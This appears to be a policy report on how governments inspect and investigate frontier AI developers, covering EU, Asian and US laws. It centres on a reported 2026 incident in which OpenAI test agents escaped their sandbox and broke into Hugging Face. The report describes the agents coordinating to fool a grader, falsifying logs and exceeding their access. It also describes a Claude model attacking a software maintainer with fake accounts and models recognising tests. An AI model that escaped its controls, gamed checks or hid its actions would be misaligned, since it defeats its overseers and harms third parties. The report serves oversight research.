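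Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets the AI Office enter a developer's premises. National authorities that police AI systems have that power under the EU's general regulation on product surveillance, which allows unannounced inspections. For high-risk systems, they can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. A national inspector could therefore enter the offices of a company that makes hiring software, but the two articles would not let the AI Office enter the laboratory that trained the underlying model. The AI Office may still be able to enter under other powers, because the act as adopted in 2024 also gave it the powers of a product authority over systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot.

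### China, South Korea and Japan

Article 19 of China's 2023 Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI services to cooperate with inspections by the authorities. Providers must explain the source, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors the technical and data support they need. The authorities can inspect a provider without first suspecting a breach. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend its service.

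The clause gives officials broad scope in what they can ask, but the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A model that a company uses only for its own research is therefore not covered. The AI Act's power to investigate systemic risk applies more directly to the model itself. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* describes American plans to test powerful models as closely resembling China's existing system. However, no American agency has an inspection power equivalent to Article 19.

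Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the science minister investigate a company after a complaint, or on suspicion that it has broken one of certain duties, such as labelling AI-generated content or managing the risks of the largest models. The minister can demand materials or send officials into the company's offices to examine its books and documents. Under South Korea's general law on administrative investigations, officials normally give seven days' written notice, cannot visit at night without consent, and must consider a request to postpone.

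The penalties behind this power are weak. The act's highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. It applies to companies that disobey an order to correct a breach, not to those that only obstruct officials. The ministry has also said it will impose no fines for at least the first year and will investigate only serious cases. A large developer that wanted to keep inspectors out would worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

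Japan relies on guidance. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to advise companies based on its findings. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no penalty for refusing and no power to search or test. Officials can still use other laws, such as the personal data law. The approach may work well with a Japanese company that deals with the same ministry every month, but a foreign developer that sells access over the internet has less to lose by ignoring the advice.

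### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It would have written CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed the centre's director. According to Haug Partners, the centre could also have made rules and overseen audits of large developers. Those developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk before deploying a new model.

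The draft was stricter than state law in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an event could count as a critical safety incident even if it hurt no one. But the draft omitted the states' clause on models that deceive their developers, and it exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less.

Most of the opposition concerned preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. The draft would have barred states from regulating how companies develop models but let them regulate how people use those models. The American Civil Liberties Union replied that this power would be illusory, because a developer may build a violation into a model during training, when the state could not act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its preemption clause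 made it do more harm than good.

On 23 July the draft's sponsors and four colleagues introduced only its part on frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* remarks that seven weeks was fast for Congress. The bill let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances. It also narrowed the preemption of state law. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states their authority over use.

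After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models and pushed for the committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act and dropped its power to override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

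### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two proposals from the first week of December. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

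| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval before release | No general licence | Required | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Conditions for a licence | Yes |
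| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Republican backing | None formally | None | One representative |

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before companies deployed them externally or internally. Covering internal use would close a gap in the state laws, which rely on developers' own summaries of the risks from that use. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. An official working inside the company could notice a breach of such a limit as it happened, whereas a regulator reading quarterly reports might find out months later.

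The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, evaluators might not move in until September 2028. By then developers would probably have replaced today's models several times.

Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted power for a "serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released before the draft text. The sponsors also promise due process and civil penalties. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text, so its details may change.

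Schiff had written in September that the most promising suggestions included "truly independent monitors" within AI companies, and that Congress should require them by law (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Under the MONITOR Act, private organisations do the verification and the government decides whether to approve the model. Hashim and colleagues consider this in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. California may try something similar. PYMNTS reported on 8 December that state lawmakers wanted to place independent auditors inside AI developers (*California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026).

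Other members of Congress would give testing to different offices. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would bar developers from selling an advanced system until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes tests that would examine training data and model weights, which makes the bill more explicit about weights than the EU's Article 92. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also included federal testing in her AI safety principles.

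None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Their chances may improve after that, since Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January. President Trump would still have to sign a bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### How dangerous must a model be?

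*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would set a high threshold for blocking a model. The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

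Suppose an evaluator finds that a released agent can reliably empty small firms' bank accounts and estimates the likely losses at $300 million. Under these terms, the government could not block the agent. A second agent might be able to cause a billion-dollar blackout, but only if used by a group that nobody has yet identified. Lawyers could argue for weeks about whether that risk was imminent.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic told Politico that the bill set out sensible policies the company had supported since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft.

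A high threshold suits a ban better than an inspection. Banning a model can disrupt every hospital and business that depends on it, and a vague standard would let an administration punish a company it disliked. But officials need the power to inspect a model well before they can prove that it threatens a billion dollars' worth of damage, because they would find that proof by inspecting it.

### Trade secrets and stolen weights

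Developers' most obvious objection to inspectors is that they may leak trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models. The laws address this mainly through duties of confidentiality. Under the AI Act, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must protect it and delete it when they no longer need it. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it publishes data it promised to keep confidential.

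These rules deter carelessness but do little to stop spies. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. They recommend deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify. They also recommend that a small group with security clearance handle relations with intelligence agencies.

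The design of an inspection matters more for protecting a model's weights than a promise of secrecy. Officials can test a model on the developer's own servers without taking a copy of the weights. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could work entirely within the company's security system, so there would be no second copy to steal. Stationing officials inside a company is safer for the weights than sending the model to a government laboratory, even though it looks like the most intrusive option.

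If a private verifier tests models for several competing developers, its staff will learn secrets from all of them, and any of those developers may later hire one of its employees. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would therefore need strict rules on conflicts of interest. Civil servants can change jobs too, but an agency can make its staff wait before joining a developer more easily than a small company that is struggling to recruit.

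### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. How much it limits an agency depends on the power the agency uses. For document demands, the Supreme Court required only that the agency have authority to investigate and that its demand be reasonably specific and relevant (*United States v. Morton Salt*, 1950). The company must also have a chance to contest the demand before it faces a penalty. An order to let officials test a model over the internet would probably raise similar questions to a demand for documents, since nobody would enter a building.

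Entering premises is harder. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to enter a business whose owner objected. This kind of warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case because the agency can show that the visit follows a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of wrongdoing. A judge can also grant it without warning the company. The requirement would barely slow a planned inspection, but it could delay entry by hours in an emergency unless the law made an exception.

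The court does allow some inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries in its past decisions (selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Frontier AI has no comparable history of close regulation. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would strengthen the government's argument, because a company that applies for a licence knows that inspection comes with it. But the court may want more than a new statute.

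Stationing officials permanently at companies has precedents outside AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and federal inspectors work in slaughterhouses every day. In 2015, China's Ministry of Public Security announced that it would set up police offices inside major internet companies, which American developers would surely cite against the idea. The nuclear example better shows how the SAFE AI Act might survive a lawsuit, because a plant's operator accepts the inspectors as a condition of its licence.

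Developers could also argue that stationing government evaluators permanently in their building amounts to taking their property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from farms that California had forced to admit union organisers. But the court treated ordinary health and safety inspections differently, particularly where a company agrees to them in return for a permit. The SAFE AI Act would be easier to defend if its sponsors made the evaluators' presence a condition of approving the model and limited what the evaluators could examine.

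### Who would do the inspecting

Even a valid power achieves little if the officials using it do not understand what they are inspecting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, notes that a requirement to pass a government assessment is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Nguyen and colleagues consider skilled testers the scarcest resource because so many work for the developers.

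In principle, the government could afford to place evaluators inside every frontier developer. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five such companies. Ten evaluators in each, at a hypothetical cost of $300,000 a person per year, would cost $15 million a year. That is 50% more than the federal testing centre's whole budget, but very little compared with what one developer spends on training. Congress could recover the money from the companies, as New York plans to do for its new office. Recruitment would be harder, because federal salaries are far below what developers offer. A few dozen experts also could not cover the frontier developers while also watching the hundreds of models below the frontier.

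The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would work around the shortage by using private organisations. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this approach by arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. The article argues that licensing verifiers would attract money and talent to a field that now depends on a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, and on whatever access they can negotiate.

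That is a good argument for paying more people to study testing, but a less convincing one against government inspectors, who could use the same new methods. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing, because there are so few developers to cover. Private verifiers could still help with specialised work, provided an official had the final say on whether a model passed.

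### What an inspector can see

Researchers also doubt that the usual form of access, an API through which testers send text and get text back, is good enough. Testers cannot see whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, and they may get only a summary of the model's reasoning. They also cannot retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability returns. A developer could even connect inspectors to a more cautious version of the model than its customers use, and the inspectors might not notice.

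Some of these problems have technical answers. The developer can switch off its filters for the test, as American companies already do for CAISI. An inspector can check that it is testing the right model by having the developer compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. If the fingerprint of the test version matches that of the version on the public servers, the weights are the same. But somebody independent has to watch the computation on both machines, which requires more access than an interface provides.

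A model that notices it is being tested is a harder problem, because it may behave well only until the test ends. The agents in the Trajectory Labs incident worked out that the website they had been given was a copy. A model with that ability might also recognise an examiner's made-up request. If it did, a clean result would prove little, even with a skilled examiner.

After release, reviewers can examine what a model did while working for real users. With a power to demand documents, they could obtain logs of agents' actions and search them for attempts to get around controls. They could also replay real tasks, which look less like tests than invented tasks do. Logs contain customers' private conversations, so inspectors would need to remove names or search the logs on the developer's systems. A model could still hide its intentions in a log it knew someone might read. With direct access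 to the weights, researchers can look for internal signs that the model believes it is being tested, but this science is young, and inspectors could not yet rely on it to certify a model.

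## Investigating an incident: the OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented AI incident so far. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published long reports on it, and officials in California and Brussels looked into it. But by early December, no government with the power to compel evidence had published findings.

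### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells, and the other was a more capable prototype that it did not plan to release. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the public internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, though nobody had told them to attack the company. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report.

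Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. It did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet |
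| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alarm, links it to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
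| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI therefore had a warning two weeks before the break-in began and learned of its part in the attack a week after the break-in ended. It concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Four inquiries

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two reports that came out on 26 August. OpenAI's is 37 pages long. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is a 91-page analysis by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The two government inquiries have produced much less written material.

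| Inquiry | Legal basis | Evidence within reach | Main finding | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Its own records and staff | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents led to the attack | How well it handled the early warnings |
| METR and Redwood | An agreement with OpenAI | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers | About 700 agents joined the attack | Causes in training, the security failures and OpenAI's response |
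| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | What a developer reports | The event fell below the reporting threshold | Everything about the cause |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Documents and answers it requests | OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was insufficient | Whether OpenAI broke the act |

OpenAI had by far the best access, and it used it to examine how it had trained the models, which outsiders could not do. It found evidence that training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. These findings are more believable because they were uncomfortable for OpenAI to publish.

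The report is weaker on human decisions. It does not explain why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. It says that incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board when the agents took over the internal service. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It also hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way because legal privilege may then make the experts' work harder for a regulator or plaintiff to obtain.

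### What METR could and could not examine

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked in OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, rather than the two they had planned. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. METR estimates that its final collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the week it studied. If OpenAI had not invited them back, the investigators would have had to base their published findings on the smaller sample.

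About 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had originally explained the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test. Locking up the answers to prevent a repeat would not remove the motive METR identified. METR also found that some agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

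Some agents had researched how to falsify or delete the records of their actions. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the messages for investigators until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out.

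Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too much for the investigators to read in full, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A second investigator could reduce this risk by using another company's model, if the developer allowed it to see the transcripts.

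METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR could not run the prototype because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

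OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also says it took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

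Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers "did a good job" but barely touched on failures in how OpenAI is run. The published findings explain in great detail what the agents did on 11 July, but no outside investigator has explained the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

### California's threshold

According to California officials, OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

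In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had compared the event with the state's definition. Three of the definition's four categories require harm of a kind that nobody suffered, so only the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer, could apply.

Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nothing published by then showed whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts. They thought the clause's exception for tests arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on set tasks, not an attack on a real company. KQED, by contrast, writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording favours Arnold and Llerena, because it excludes only evaluations meant to provoke the deception itself. The requirement that the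 episode show a materially increased risk of catastrophe looked hardest to satisfy, because the financial damage was limited and no one was injured.

METR's report came out 16 days after the hearing and strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive by documenting that some of them falsified their own records. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, which is not obviously a control or a monitor. The catastrophe requirement would still be a serious obstacle. But officials had reached their conclusion before any outside analysis of the transcripts was public, and SB 53 gave the office no way to obtain the transcripts itself. Arnold and Llerena object that this is circular, because a developer needs to report only if certain facts are true, but officials often need a report to find out whether they are.

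California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced a separate investigation. Members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reports that they have had little success. OpenAI now says SB 53 should be stronger. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill's author believes it would have covered the attack.

### Where the EU case stands

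The European Commission started talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it could compel either to answer. Foo reported the talks in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* on 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Anthropic was involved because its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

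The date of the requests is slightly unclear. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described early September requests to unnamed developers about security, safety and copyright. According to later reports, the Commission sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, so there may have been two rounds.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, and several other outlets followed, but it had not formally become one by 6 December. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that officials had "only sent requests for information" and were assessing the replies. It also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings that could open in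 December or slip to January, and could lead to fines.

According to those sources, the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. It has not published the companies' replies. The AI Office can compel documents and, in some circumstances, test a model, so it could examine the subjects that METR had agreed to leave alone. For instance, it could ask OpenAI for the messages that on-call staff exchanged on 27 June. OpenAI might respond that the act does not cover the matter.

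### Was it a serious incident?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack under the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article but say the act's definition arguably would not cover the attack, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property.

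The last item is the easiest to contest. After a break-in, a company has to rebuild its servers, replace its passwords and find out what the intruders took. A large enough break-in qualifies if "property" includes computer systems and the cost of repairing them, but almost no hack qualifies if the term covers only physical damage. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised it for this. The incident could also involve fundamental rights if agents exposed personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

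The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a court could decide that the Commission had added a category that legislators left out. But they show companies how the enforcer interprets the law, and a developer that ignores them is relying on winning a lawsuit. Reporting has relatively few drawbacks. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that, under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

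OpenAI has also signed the EU code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Its staff linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. If the five days ran from then, a first report would have been due by 25 July.

Another objection is that the prototype that did most of the damage was never on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, about a separate incident, points out that the reporting duty applies once a model is on the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers raised similar doubts as soon as news of the inquiry came out.

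The Commission has at least two possible answers. First, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of that model, although the copies in the test had fewer safeguards and played a smaller role. Second, Article 55 of the act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is probably the better one because it concerns the tests OpenAI chose to run rather than the harm that resulted, so it does not depend on the definition of a serious incident. It still applies only to models that the act covers, so the prototype remains a problem.

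### When the tester is a government

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in the same month. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that during one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

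It then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so mistaking the scenario for a simulation probably doesn't explain them. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also flagged the scenario as a test more often, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

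METR could not have run this experiment on OpenAI's prototype because access to it was restricted. The institute still had the model and knew exactly how it had set up the test, but it was examining an event that it had helped cause. A government evaluator in that position may prefer to write about the model's character than about its own decision to leave the internet connected, while a developer may prefer the reverse. Anthropic nevertheless criticized its own model, calling its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

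Two accounts from parties with different interests are a useful check on each other, but neither party is independent. If the victim had suffered serious damage, the British government would have had to decide whether its own institute was at fault. A body that investigates but does not test or regulate could answer that question more credibly.

### A standing investigator

Transport has had such bodies for decades. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It can subpoena evidence but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's regulators. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" on this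 model in 2017.

The Hugging Face attack revived the idea of independent investigations, though not always by a government board. A week after OpenAI's announcement, METR urged companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious cases investigated in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have investigative powers and think outside auditors would be well placed to gather the facts. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents.

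A board would need evidence, and nobody currently has to keep it. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or which evidence developers must preserve. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators would need, including logs of an agent's actions, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent could use. It also describes the agent's written reasoning as useful. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests.

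Suppose a board had existed in July. Hugging Face announces the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI identifies the agents as its own and must notify the board at once. The board orders OpenAI to preserve the transcripts, the message board and a working copy of the prototype. Its investigators interview the researchers and the on-call staff. They choose their own sample of transcripts, run the prototype on OpenAI's computers, and publish preliminary facts within a month. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but the board decides whether to make them.

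The most serious objection is that the comparison with aircraft makes AI failures seem easier to explain than they are. Investigators can often trace a crash to a cracked part or a misread instrument, and engineers know how to fix both. A neural network has no part that corresponds to the decision to attack Hugging Face. Even with all its own records, OpenAI could say only that its training "may have" reinforced the behaviour. A board might therefore establish what happened but not why. It could still use ordinary methods to investigate the alarms that people overlooked.

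Speed is another difficulty. The NTSB commonly takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, by which time a developer may have replaced the model twice. METR took about four weeks, but only because it narrowed its questions and relied on AI agents for much of the reading. Preliminary reports would help with urgent fixes, as they do in aviation.

Developers also worry about secrets and lawsuits. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages but generally allows the facts its investigators collect. The same rule for AI would make engineers more willing to talk, while still leaving a victim such as Hugging Face with evidence to use in court. Compelling companies to cooperate might still reduce goodwill. METR says OpenAI's staff were very forthcoming, whereas people under subpoena tend to answer only what a lawyer tells them they must. But OpenAI let METR in voluntarily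 and on its own terms, and a less cooperative company could have refused.

A board would also have to find experts who do not depend on the companies. The NTSB partly solves this problem by letting manufacturers and airlines contribute specialists to an investigation, while keeping lawyers out and writing the conclusions itself. But there are so few frontier developers that a rival's engineers may be the only other people who understand the system, and OpenAI is unlikely to want Anthropic's staff reading its logs.

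The United States has already tried a similar board for computer security. President Biden's administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry, but the board could not issue subpoenas. In 2024 it found that a major breach of Microsoft's email service had been preventable, which showed that such a board could criticise a powerful company. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. It could do this because an executive order had created the board. An AI board would be better protected if a statute created it and gave its members fixed terms.

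Even a well-protected national board would have trouble with incidents that cross borders. An international aviation agreement makes the country where a crash happens responsible for investigating it, and lets the countries that designed and built the aircraft send representatives. No such agreement exists for AI. If one had applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would have led the investigation and the United States could have sent representatives.

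## Orders, withdrawals and fines

A government that finds a problem in a released model can start by asking the developer to fix it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 15 states joined in demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Such a demand has no legal force by itself, but officials with the right powers can order a particular fix, restrict who may use the model or what it can do, take it off the market, or fine the developer.

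| Law | Order a fix | Restrict or withdraw a model | Maximum fine | Grace period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement began on 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Only through other laws | Only through other laws | $1 million per violation | None; in force since 1 January 2026 |
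| New York RAISE Act | Only through other laws | Only through other laws | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only through other laws | Only through other laws | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Yes | The science minister can order a company to stop a breach | 30 million won, about $20,000 | No fines until at least January 2027 |

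### How the EU can act against a model

The European Commission's *Article 93*, from its online edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission "request" that a developer meet its general duties, such as keeping technical documentation. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. Finally, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, so these requests are orders in practice.

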